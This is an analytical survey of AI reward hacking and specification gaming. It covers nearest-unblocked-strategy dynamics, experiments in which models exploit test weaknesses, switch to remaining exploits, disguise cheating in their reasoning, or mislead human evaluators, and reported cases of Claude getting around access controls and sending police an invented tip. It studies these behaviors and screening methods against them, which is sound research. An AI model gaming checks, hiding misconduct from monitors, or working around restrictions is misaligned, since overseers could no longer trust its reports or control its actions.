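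Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or locate in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful. They conclude that developers need a limit on optimization. The inability to measure the tail is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the worst case is likely, because the tail might be light. Developers can also have people judge samples of plans as optimization proceeds, which would reveal any decline in quality that the judges can see.

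### How much information a safe objective needs

The tail theorems treat a proxy's errors as given. Marklund and colleagues instead ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent about people's preferences to prevent a catastrophe. In their model, a very capable agent learns how the world works and then optimizes a fixed objective over outcomes. A result is catastrophic if its value is below a safety threshold, which is no higher than the value that the best policy chosen in ignorance would achieve.

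Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the objective must carry about what people value:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(*v* ‖ *e*)

Here *v* is the safety threshold, and *e* is slightly more than the average value the outcome would have if the agent optimized an objective unrelated to people's preferences. KL(*v* ‖ *e*) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *v* and one that lands heads with probability *e*. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This factor is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, so it is large when safe outcomes are rare.

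The other factor is 1/*p*, where *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's *attainability* is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective must include many safe alternatives. It needs roughly 1/*p* of them before one is likely to be attainable.

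Marklund and colleagues prove the result for a toy case that shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and one in 1,000 is attainable. The outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups, and one group is chosen at random to be attainable. The agent picks the outcome in that group that the objective ranks highest. For a 90% chance of a safe result, the objective must rank a safe outcome first in about 900 groups, whereas an uninformed objective would do so in about 10. Raising the chance for one group from 1% to 90% takes at least 5.5 bits of information. Information about one group doesn't help with any other, so all 1,000 groups together require at least 5,500 bits.

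Even if only one outcome in a million were attainable, the total information would be less than a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they treat each outcome as a complete record of the prompts, data and logs that a coding agent will encounter. They suggest that one such record might take terabytes to specify and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of these records.

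The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable. The first assumption rules out generalizing from examples. An agent that knew one blackout was bad would have no reason to think the next one would be bad, and two logs that differed by a single timestamp could have unrelated values. Much of the terabyte estimate depends on this assumption, because an agent that could generalize would not need to be told the value of every possible log separately.

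### Whether generalization removes the problem

Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes belong to known categories. Every outcome in a category has the same value, and the values of different categories are independent. The bound has the same form as before, but *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable *category*, meaning the chance that the agent can bring about at least one of its outcomes. (This is exact if each policy leads to a single certain outcome.)

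They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable. The category is then no easier to reach than any single outcome in it, and 1/*p* stays in the millions or billions.

This reply depends on which outcomes fall into a category. Suppose a category contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the chance *p* that the agent can reach at least one of them is also one in 1,000. If their chances are independent, *p* is about 63%, and 1/*p* falls from 1,000 to about 1.6.

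The grid seems closer to the second case. "The power stayed on and nothing broke" describes an enormous number of possible logs, with different weather, customers and timestamps. The agent almost certainly can't attain a given log, because it doesn't control the weather. But in nearly every possible world, some log that fits the description is attainable. If people's values can be described in categories this broad, the attainability factor may be small.

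Broad categories can contain bad outcomes. The power might have stayed on because the agent disconnected a hospital that was overloading the network, or because it loosened every safety threshold and the weather happened to be favorable. Excluding such cases makes the categories narrower and more numerous. The worry therefore remains in a weaker form, which depends on whether people can describe what they want in categories that are broad enough to be attainable but contain no terrible outcomes that a capable agent would find. The second theorem does not resolve this question, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work.

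### The objection that a check can only be passed

Much of this mathematics concerns scores that can keep rising, but most success checks only pass or fail a plan. A plan that passes gains nothing by passing more easily, and generating more plans does not strengthen the selection. In group-relative training of the kind Zhang used, a group of attempts that all pass produces no learning signal. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward can prevent the failure in their theorems.

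A limit on the score is a good reason to doubt that optimizing for checked success always drives plans to extremes, but it is not enough by itself. In the railroad example, Cross and colleagues used scores between 0 and 1, and the flawed proxy gave 0.9 to the best setting and 1.0 to the crash. It helps more if many good outcomes share the top score. Cross and colleagues prove that when people consider some states perfect and their values take at least three levels, a proxy can guarantee the worst result only if it is wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. With 30 perfect states out of 100, the proxy must be wrong about at least 31. A check that passes every acceptable plan is protected in this way, though a bad plan that also passes might still be chosen over them.

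Passing can itself also be an extreme result. If only one plan in a million passes, those that do may be very unusual. The impossible coding tasks in ImpossibleBench had ordinary pass-or-fail tests, but every solution that passed them was a cheat.

Even when passing is easy, an agent that estimates each plan's chance of passing can still be under pressure to raise that chance from 99% to 99.9% and beyond. The grid agent could get closer to certainty by editing the simulator as well as improving its code. The strength of this pressure depends on who selects the plan. A developer who runs each plan ten times can't distinguish 99% from 99.9%, and training on so few attempts would barely reward the difference. An agent that compares predicted chances while planning might act on the difference, unless it also counts the extra effort against a plan.

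Developers with several passing plans may well choose the fastest or the cheapest, which turns a pass-or-fail check into a graded score. Making a backup or asking for permission takes time and doesn't improve the test result, so this choice favors plans that skip such steps. The effect is weaker if developers set a generous time limit and ignore differences in speed within it.

Scoring models on many tasks at once has a similar effect. Each test has a maximum score, but a company that compares models by how many of 1,000 tasks they pass uses a scale with 1,001 levels. A shortcut that works on many tasks can then determine which model scores highest. Long jobs also require more reliability at each step. If a job has 20 steps and each passes its check 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires about 99.5% reliability at every step.

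Pass-or-fail scoring also hides how bad a failure is. Kwa and colleagues make the related point that a stock-trading agent has no reason to care about very large losses if its rewards are limited to a fixed range. Suppose a check gives zero both for a missed deadline and for a burned-out transformer. A plan that passes 99% of the time and otherwise destroys equipment would score higher than one that passes 98% of the time and otherwise does nothing.

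There is little pressure toward extreme plans when a task is fairly easy, developers choose at random among the plans that pass, and neither they nor the agent rank those plans by speed, cost or predicted reliability. The selected plans are then ordinary plans that happen to work. Some may still be harmful, in the proportion given by the odds formula, but more search does not make them more extreme. Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues allows pass-or-fail objectives, but it is consistent with this because their agent breaks ties by a fixed rule unrelated to what people value. A random choice among ordinary working plans instead keeps whatever safety the base distribution had.

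## Nearest unblocked strategies: what happens when known harms are forbidden one by one

Developers who catch a harmful plan usually forbid it. If the grid utility noticed its agent loosening the safety thresholds, it could subtract a large penalty from the score of any plan that changes a threshold. But the agent would still score better with fewer outages, and protective shutdowns would still cause most of them, so its next plan may suppress shutdowns in some other way. A *nearest unblocked strategy* is the permitted option most similar to a forbidden one.

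### How a prohibition redirects the search

Suppose the agent ranks five plans by expected outages per year. Three are harmful because they keep overloaded equipment running. The utility forbids threshold changes and, after seeing what the agent does next, also forbids changes to how the software averages sensor readings.

| Plan | Outages per year | Rank with no rules | Rank after one rule | Rank after two rules |
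|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen the shutdown thresholds (harmful) | 5 | 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Average readings over a longer period, which hides brief overloads (harmful) | 6 | 2 | 1 | Forbidden |
| Wait ten minutes before each shutdown (harmful) | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Replace worn equipment | 20 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Change nothing | 30 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

After two rounds of patching, the highest-scoring plan is still harmful. All three harmful plans score well for the same reason, which neither rule removes. A third rule, against delaying shutdowns, would make replacing equipment the highest-scoring plan. Patching therefore works if only a few harmful plans outscore the best honest one and the agent does not find more.

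A larger penalty helps only with the plans it covers. The penalty on threshold changes must be worth more than 15 outages before the agent prefers replacing equipment to loosening thresholds. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not affect the plan that averages readings.

The utility could try a broader rule, such as forbidding anything that makes protective shutdowns rarer. That would block all three harmful plans, but it would also block replacing worn equipment, because sound equipment shuts down less often.

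In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, Yudkowsky describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it considers cocaine, and when they penalize every listed drug, it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to force any drug on anyone, it plans to build a separate machine to force drugs on people, then to pay people to do it, and finally to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After the programmers forbid all of this, the AI goes back to doing chores and the problem seems solved. But it keeps becoming more capable until nobody can edit its goals against its will, and then it finds that it could alter people's brains directly.

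In the sequence, unlike in the table, the list of plans grows as the AI becomes more capable. Good behavior after the latest patch may only mean that the AI has not yet found the next harmful plan. Yudkowsky allows that the story could end well if the AI reliably checked new kinds of plans with its users and let them change its goals, but he would not want to depend on this.

An early real case is Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame around 1980. Its fleets swapped damaged warships with the fuel ships behind them, which the rules allowed but players had rarely done. The organizers changed the rules to make swapping slower. Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself to keep the fleet agile.

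### Three preconditions

Yudkowsky expects the problem when three things are true:

- The AI searches for whatever achieves a result, so blocking one plan can lead it to another that achieves the same result.
- The domain is too rich for people to list every plan that would work like the forbidden one.
- Nobody can specify completely what people value in that domain.

Patching works in tic-tac-toe because the domain is small. If people forbid a program to play in the center, they can examine the other eight squares and confirm that none has the same strategic role, so one rule is enough.

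Chess has far too many bad positions to list, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so a program can aim directly at winning without such a list. The assertion that repaired AppWorld's payment task worked for a similar reason. It required an exact number of requests, which ruled out every duplicate at once.

Training can satisfy the condition about search even if the model itself never compares alternatives. The model still produces varied attempts, and training reinforces whichever of them earn reward. If developers block one exploit and another appears by chance, the new exploit's share of attempts can grow according to the odds formula.

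The word "nearest" can also be misleading, because the replacement can look very different from the forbidden plan even though it needs to share whatever made that plan score well. Waiting ten minutes before a shutdown and changing a threshold might involve separate parts of the grid's software, and a reviewer comparing the two edits might not see a connection.

### Experiments that closed some exploits and left others

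In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on tests that had three known weaknesses. A program could end the test run early, return an object that counted as equal to any answer, or alter how the results were reported. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if it scored at least 80% on these tests but less than 10% on a complete set of tests. After about 180 training steps, roughly 40% of attempts were cheating. They then copied the model several times and trained each copy further with a different reward, without telling it that anything had changed.

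For three copies, they fixed two of the weaknesses and left one open. Within 60 steps, cheating had moved to whichever weakness remained:

| Weakness left open | Attempts exploiting it after 60 steps |
|---|---|
| Objects that count as equal to any answer | 61% |
| Altered reporting of results | 54% |
| Ending the test run early | 49% |

The open weakness accounted for 85% to 91% of all cheating in each copy. When the researchers asked the models directly about cheating solutions, the models became better at explaining the remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before they began using it more. Cheating had been heading toward about 65% in the original run, so fixing two of the three weaknesses made at most a modest difference.

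Another copy earned reward from the complete tests. Its cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while honest solutions recovered. After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues switched this copy back to the flawed tests. Within 22 steps, a quarter of its attempts were cheating again, a level that had taken 164 steps to reach the first time. The model's ability to explain the exploits had barely changed in the meantime, which suggests that the accurate tests stopped the cheating without removing the knowledge behind it. A developer who later introduces a flawed check could see cheating return much faster than it first appeared.

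The switch experiments used one fairly small model and weaknesses the researchers already knew about. They show that a cheating model can switch to another exploit that earns reward, but they don't measure how often real training environments contain another one.

An exploit can also fail without anyone blocking it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models could rewrite the tests that determined their reward. At first they wrote new tests that their own programs failed. They then switched to solving the problems properly, and when that also earned too little reward, they went back to rewriting the tests, but in a different way. A developer who looked during the middle stage might have concluded that the cheating had stopped for good.

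In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test of forbidding harms one by one. They built 72 simulations of rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with the later amendments removed. One model proposed strategies for someone subject to the rules, and a second model worked out the consequences and scored them. Each time a strategy succeeded by exploiting a loophole, the system wrote a rule against it and added the rule to the first model's instructions. Later strategies that broke the rule earned nothing.

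The trained model found loopholes corresponding to 61% of the historical amendments. In five simulations, Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100, and the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many of the added rules targeted the visible wording of a strategy, so later strategies could comply with the rules and still use the same mechanism. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

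One of the simulations, on US drug patents, followed the order of the real reforms. The first rule ended repeated 30-month delays to generic competitors, which Congress limited to one delay in 2003. The next rules restricted payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later rules covered minor reformulations used to extend protection. Congress has considered bills on this practice but has not passed them. Liu and colleagues describe the matching order as a tendency, and the model's original training data may well have included accounts of these reforms. Yudkowsky also cites human law as evidence, because businesses often respond to a ban by adopting the closest legal practice.

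Some details make the result less bleak. Most simulations reached their highest scores early, and strategies that reused an old mechanism in later rounds often scored poorly. Patching may therefore have made loopholes less rewarding without eliminating them. The reward also favored strategies that beat the best previous score, which pushed the model unusually hard to keep searching. Because a language model simulated the consequences, the experiment is weak evidence of how often such loopholes would work in real institutions.

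### Where blocking worked

Blocking can be very effective if honest work is a practical alternative. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multistep tasks with shortcuts available, then made the shortcuts harder to reach. Exploits dropped steeply with no real loss of task success, a result Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey.

One task asked the agent to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log file, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. In one run, o3 found a grader file that already contained the answers and copied them in two steps. When Thaman made that file's folder inaccessible, o3 solved the task honestly. One block was enough because the next-best plan was only about six steps longer. Models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, which fits the ranked table if harder tasks push honest plans down the list.

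Thaman's fix left no answers for the agent to copy, so it did not depend on the agent obeying a rule. Penalties can also work, but only if the cheating is detected. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a model that had already learned to cheat from its early training examples. Subtracting a fixed penalty for detected cheating kept the cheating rate below 20% and let real performance keep improving. Removing the bad examples before training worked better and kept cheating near zero throughout. Removing them changes the base distribution, so there is less of a habit to suppress later.

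Prompt-based interventions also kept cheating below 20% in that experiment, but the stricter of two variants reduced genuine success to zero. Because a low cheating rate can mean that a model has stopped solving anything, developers also need to measure genuine success before they conclude that a block worked.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a combination of several kinds of blocking. The developer ran each submitted solution in a separate environment, so the agent's changes to its own workspace could not directly affect the tests. It also deleted project history that might reveal the answer. A second model then examined every passing submission for cheating, and submissions it classified as successful cheating earned nothing. Because this model wasn't limited to a list of known exploits, it could catch a new variant if it recognized it as cheating. Other models looked for gaps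 in the tests, which would let the developer fix a weakness as well as punish its use.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Arbital that the problem counts against designs that tell a system to maximize X except by doing Y. That approach looked "totally doomed" to him, because the exception is another rough stand-in for what people want, and he doubted that researchers would seriously pursue it. He argued that if people cannot define their goal explicitly, they should build a system that does not maximize an explicit definition.

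Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced AI would search a rich space for the best-scoring option at all. One proposed alternative is an agent that takes the actions its overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky expected that, once someone worked out the details, such an agent would at some point search for whatever gets the most approval.

Christiano was right that the problem requires certain conditions, but developers have not entirely avoided the design he rejected. Rewarding a model for passing tests, except when a judge detects cheating, has the form "maximize X, except Y." The experiments by Beigi and colleagues show what can happen when such training has gaps. But a model trained this way does not necessarily make decisions this way. As Turner suggests, training could produce an agent with settled habits of honesty, which does not look for a substitute when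 someone blocks its plan. A model may therefore avoid the problem in the way Christiano described, but developers would have to show that it does.

### Armstrong's proposal and models that understand the rule

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed making the AI learn the general pattern behind the patches. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one, and each time they add a rule. The robot should infer from these rules that people don't want it to break vases. Armstrong pointed out that even the rule about white vases requires some generalization, since it has to apply in every location and lighting condition. He left open whether an AI could learn enough from such examples, and worried that it might learn to manipulate people instead.

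Yudkowsky doubted that examples would be enough. "Poisonous" is a single word, but it describes an extremely complicated set of molecules, and he thought "low-value" was more complicated still. This objection is weaker for language models, which learn many human concepts from text before anyone gives them a rule. A current model is unlikely to treat a ban on breaking white vases as permission to break blue ones. But Armstrong's proposal also requires these concepts to guide the model's actions.

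In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this while training four open models. The models' instructions described three ways of cheating on the tests, and different versions ranged from requesting these methods to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it. When asked, one model could still identify the methods as cheating, yet it described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

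The model trained by Beigi and colleagues also came to recognize its own cheating. When the researchers repeatedly asked it about the same set of cheating solutions, the share of answers acknowledging that the solution was wrong rose from 11% at step 40 to 74% at step 200. In one late attempt, the model wrote that its program did not solve the problem and added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." A better explanation of the rule would not have helped much, because the model already recognized that its output failed the task.

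These experiments are a harsh test of Armstrong's idea because the training rewarded the models for ignoring what they understood. Hu and colleagues used tasks that the models almost never solved honestly. Their prohibition described exactly how to cheat, and breaking it carried no penalty. Models that have finished training can respond much better to instructions. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, stricter wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short impossible tasks, though it helped much less on larger projects. Understanding a rule seems to help most when earlier training has taught the model to follow similar rules and later training does not reward breaking them.

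Models may also fail to recognize a new variant as a violation. When Liu and colleagues asked their trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It was better at recognizing loopholes with obvious legal or ethical problems than those that relied on procedural ambiguity. Still, Hu and colleagues found that fewer cheating solutions got through when the coding agent or another agent reviewed the code before delivery, although the other agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

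Replacement strategies can be harder to detect as well as harder to classify. When Hu and colleagues told models not to cheat, the models often hid or disguised their cheating in their written reasoning.

### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) provides evidence from outside deliberately flawed training environments. In most of the cases it covers, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude models got around access controls on data and limits on one of their own tools, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents it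 disclosed earlier.

These cases resemble the ranked table because an obstacle blocked one way to finish a task and the model found another. But Anthropic selected them because something had gone wrong, so they do not show how often Claude meets a restriction and stops. They also do not show whether the model interpreted each restriction as a prohibition or as a technical fault to work around, like a broken link. The remedy depends on which it was, because a clearer explanation could fix a misunderstanding but might do little if the model recognized the prohibition and broke it anyway.

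A list of prohibitions can fail even when a model has no strong incentive to get around it. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things and making destructive submissions. They did not rule out submitting forms, and the model used one to send the police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. No rule had blocked an earlier version of this plan, so it is not a clear example of a nearest unblocked strategy. But it is a reason not to rely on a model to infer the purpose of a list, since most people given those instructions would understand that they should not make up evidence for the police.

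Yudkowsky recommended listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. A grid agent allowed only to schedule maintenance and order replacement parts could not loosen a threshold, average the readings differently or delay a shutdown. It also could not correct a threshold that someone had set dangerously high. Anthropic immediately responded with a blunt restriction of this kind, turning off live internet access for all of its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior. This prevents many actions that nobody has thought to forbid, but it also stops Anthropic from testing how its models behave on the live internet.

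## Why the side effects that remain tend to be the hardest to detect

Developers can only forbid a harm that somebody has noticed, and they notice some harms much more readily than others. Conclusion C is that hard-to-detect plans therefore make up a larger share of the harmful plans after screening than they did before it. This follows from arithmetic alone whenever reviewers catch some kinds of harmful plan more often than others. It does not imply that hidden harms have become more numerous, or that they are large.

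### What screening does on the hard task

In the earlier example of 10,000 plans, 9.9 clean plans and 30 harmful ones pass the success check on the hard task. Suppose 24 of the harmful plans are conspicuous and a reviewer catches 95% of them. The other 6 are quiet, and the reviewer catches only 10% of those. Assume the reviewer never rejects a clean plan.

| Kind of plan | Before screening | Share | After screening | Share |
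|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.9 | 25% | 9.9 | 60% |
| Conspicuously harmful | 24 | 60% | 1.2 | 7% |
| Quietly harmful | 6 | 15% | 5.4 | 33% |

When a developer needs one working plan and keeps drawing until the reviewer accepts one, screening reduces the chance of ending up with a harmful plan from 75% to 40%. But it raises the chance of ending up with a quietly harmful plan, whose harm nobody has spotted, from 15% to 33%.

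Screening removes 10% of the quiet plans, but their share of the remaining plans rises because it removes 59% of plans overall. On the easy task, where nearly all passing plans are clean, it removes only about 1% of plans. If the shortcuts there had the same mix of conspicuous and quiet plans, screening would lower the chance of quiet harm from 0.36% to 0.33%. Quiet plans would still rise from 20% to 82% of the harmful plans, as they do on the harder task, so Conclusion C holds on both.

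### Filtering with a detector and training on its verdicts

So far the reviewer's verdict has only decided which plans to keep. If the developer also trains the agent on the accepted plans, the verdict affects what the agent proposes next. Suppose that in a second round the agent proposes each kind of plan in the same proportion as in the accepted mix, and the pass rates and reviewer stay the same. Quiet plans then make up about 98% of accepted plans, and clean plans make up less than 1%.

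Much of that jump comes from assuming that clean plans still rarely succeed. If they succeeded as often as shortcuts, the quiet share would stay at about 33%.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a similar comparison for whole models. A developer has a list of training methods, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer picks methods at random, tests each finished model and discards the failures, half of the models that pass are aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, only about 10% of the resulting models would be aligned by the post's estimate, the same share as with no test.

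The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgment about how training would go, based on the assumption that any misaligned model that fails the test is very similar to a misaligned model that passes. Training could then satisfy the test with a small change that leaves the misalignment in place. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The method works if the question is a surprise, but not if people have already seen the sentence on a poster offering a cash prize, because they will look up the translation.

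How well a filter works depends on its test and on the models it receives. If 1% of the methods produce aligned models, and those models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that ordinary training objectives include many measures that correlate with alignment, so developers cannot keep all of them out of training. It argues that some are more useful in training and others are more useful held out for testing. Training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal bad behavior instead of avoiding it, but it can also produce honesty, as the title of *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) indicates.

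### Whether training can find the quiet plans

The second round of the example assumes that the reviewer keeps making the same mistakes and that developers do not remove the causes of the harms they catch. Most importantly, it assumes that quiet plans, whose harms the reviewer misses, exist in the base distribution or that a search can reach them. If the agent never produces such plans, the reviewer's blind spots do no damage.

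*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this assumption by training a small model on math problems. A second language model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns of such answers studied, and without help the model did not learn to exploit the judges within 300 training steps.

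The researchers therefore added the patterns to the model's earlier training examples in varying amounts. They multiplied how often the model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, the first pattern it exploited had the highest product. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate came first in only 6 of those runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often the only attempt in its group to earn reward.

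Later in training, how well a pattern evaded the judge mattered more. In six runs, including some follow-up experiments, a second pattern spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once one pattern fills most of a group of attempts, another can gain only if it gets past the judge more reliably. In one run, however, the better-accepted pattern had already disappeared from the model's answers, and the first pattern remained dominant. Repeated selection can thus move a model toward the behaviors its detector misses most, but only among those it still produces.

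Models sometimes find a blind spot without anyone planting examples. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, training against a judge collapsed in five of ten runs after the model found one of the judge's errors. Most of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. But in Zhang's experiment, the incorrect programs that passed weak tests did not become more common. Zhang could also predict which tasks would reward incorrect programs by sampling 16 solutions per task from the untrained model. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with what happened in training, so a developer can find some of these gaps in advance.

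These experiments also show that how hard something is to detect depends on the reviewer. One judge accepted a lone brace as the answer to 63% of the math problems, though a person would easily see that it was wrong. The harms that remain after screening are the ones a particular reviewer missed, and a different reviewer might catch them immediately.

### Training on approval can make evaluators less accurate

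A more worrying possibility is that training produces errors that fool many kinds of reviewer, including people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. The study used automated substitutes for human ratings during training, then asked people to judge the results, giving them three minutes to check an answer about a long text or ten minutes to check a program.

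| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the outputs produced after RLHF, so carelessness does not explain the change. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while those of the original model typically failed the first one. Obvious errors became rarer and the remaining ones were harder to find, which is close to what conclusion C predicts.

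Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems in their paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program had cut the texts so short that they no longer contained enough information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models never received the texts, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the researchers fixed these problems in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

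Truncating the texts again in the new setup prevented most of the improvement but did not restore the original pattern, so missing information was not the whole cause. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues defended their setup in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They wrote that popular training software often truncates inputs and that real reviewers do not have time to check long documents.

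The human data still show that training a model can make people worse at spotting its errors, but the question-answering model in this study could rarely learn to answer correctly. This resembles the hard task, where honest success is rare and a persuasive failure earns the same reward as a success. The study is much weaker evidence about training in which honest work is feasible.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) varied how often honest work succeeded. Small models answered grade-school math problems, judged their own answers without seeing the correct ones, and were trained to produce more of the answers they had accepted. Zhou first kept accuracy low by preventing the models from reasoning in steps. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Wrong answers did not become much more common, but a frozen copy of the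 original judge accepted 89% of them after training, up from 65%. When the models could reason normally, accuracy was around 80% and the judge overestimated it by only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

Other judges also missed many of the wrong answers. A model from the Llama family accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and one from the Gemma family accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even a panel of three judges whose approval had to be unanimous accepted 55%. Adding judges helped far less than changing the procedure so that the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. With that change, the judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers.

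A stronger judge can also help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a judge awarding credit for each item on a checklist. A panel of three stronger models checked the credits but did not influence training. The share of newly earned medical credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% under a weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under a strong one. The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training under either judge, so the weak judge's errors became more frequent without shifting toward subtler kinds. Conclusion C predicts a shift toward harder-to-detect errors only where a judge catches some kinds more reliably than others, and the kinds in this study may not have differed enough in that respect.

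Other work measured features of answers that could make errors harder to notice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased deceptive claims more when the model did not know the truth than when it knew the truth was unfavorable. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found that preference training made models commit more firmly to deceptive answers, while the beliefs they reported hardly changed. Among answers that were deceptive both before and after training, the share with high commitment rose from 5% to 40% on one benchmark and from 8% to 37% on another. A firm tone may discourage people from checking an answer, but these measurements do not establish how many people it would fool.

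### Remedies that clear only the standard tests

Developers may also try to remove a harm's cause instead of screening for it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined remedies for models that had learned bad behavior from narrow training data, such as insecure code, and then behaved badly on unrelated topics. One remedy was to mix the bad examples with ordinary helpful ones. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When the researchers asked the same questions but requested the answers as Python code, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

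Training on up to 10,000 helpful examples afterward also produced models that looked safe on the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original code. The remedies reduced bad behavior overall, including on prompts with these cues. But the bad behavior that remained was concentrated on prompts the usual tests did not cover, much as plans with hard-to-detect side effects make up most of those that pass screening. Unlike those plans, these models had not been selected for passing the tests. The experiments used deliberately bad data, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

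### Whether the hidden harms are also the large ones

Conclusion C does not establish how large the remaining harms are. Large harms are often easier to detect, and when they are, screening removes them first and leaves mostly small ones. For example, shutting down half the grid during a test is easier to notice than making a maintenance report slightly inaccurate. Reviewers also usually look hardest for the worst outcomes.

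Screening can make the average accepted plan better or worse, depending on how much damage the quiet plans do. Suppose each conspicuous plan in the hard-task example does 10 units of damage and each quiet plan does 1. Screening then reduces the average damage per accepted plan from about 6 units to about 1. If each quiet plan does 100 units instead, screening raises the average from 21 to 33. The average stays the same when a quiet plan does about three times as much damage as a conspicuous one. Even above that point, screening reduces the total damage from a fixed batch of plans, but the average matters to a developer who keeps drawing plans until one is accepted.

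Even a large harm, such as a blackout caused by neglected maintenance, can be hard to detect if it comes after the review. If a plan raises the annual chance of a blackout from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the chance of a year without a blackout falls only from 99.9% to 99%, so a trouble-free year gives reviewers little evidence about whether the plan has added risk.

Harm can also be hard to detect when it is spread across many people. A billing error of ten cents a month is too small for most customers to question, but across a million customers it comes to $1.2 million a year. A reviewer who examines individual accounts may see nothing worth reporting, though comparing total revenue with total usage could reveal the error quickly.

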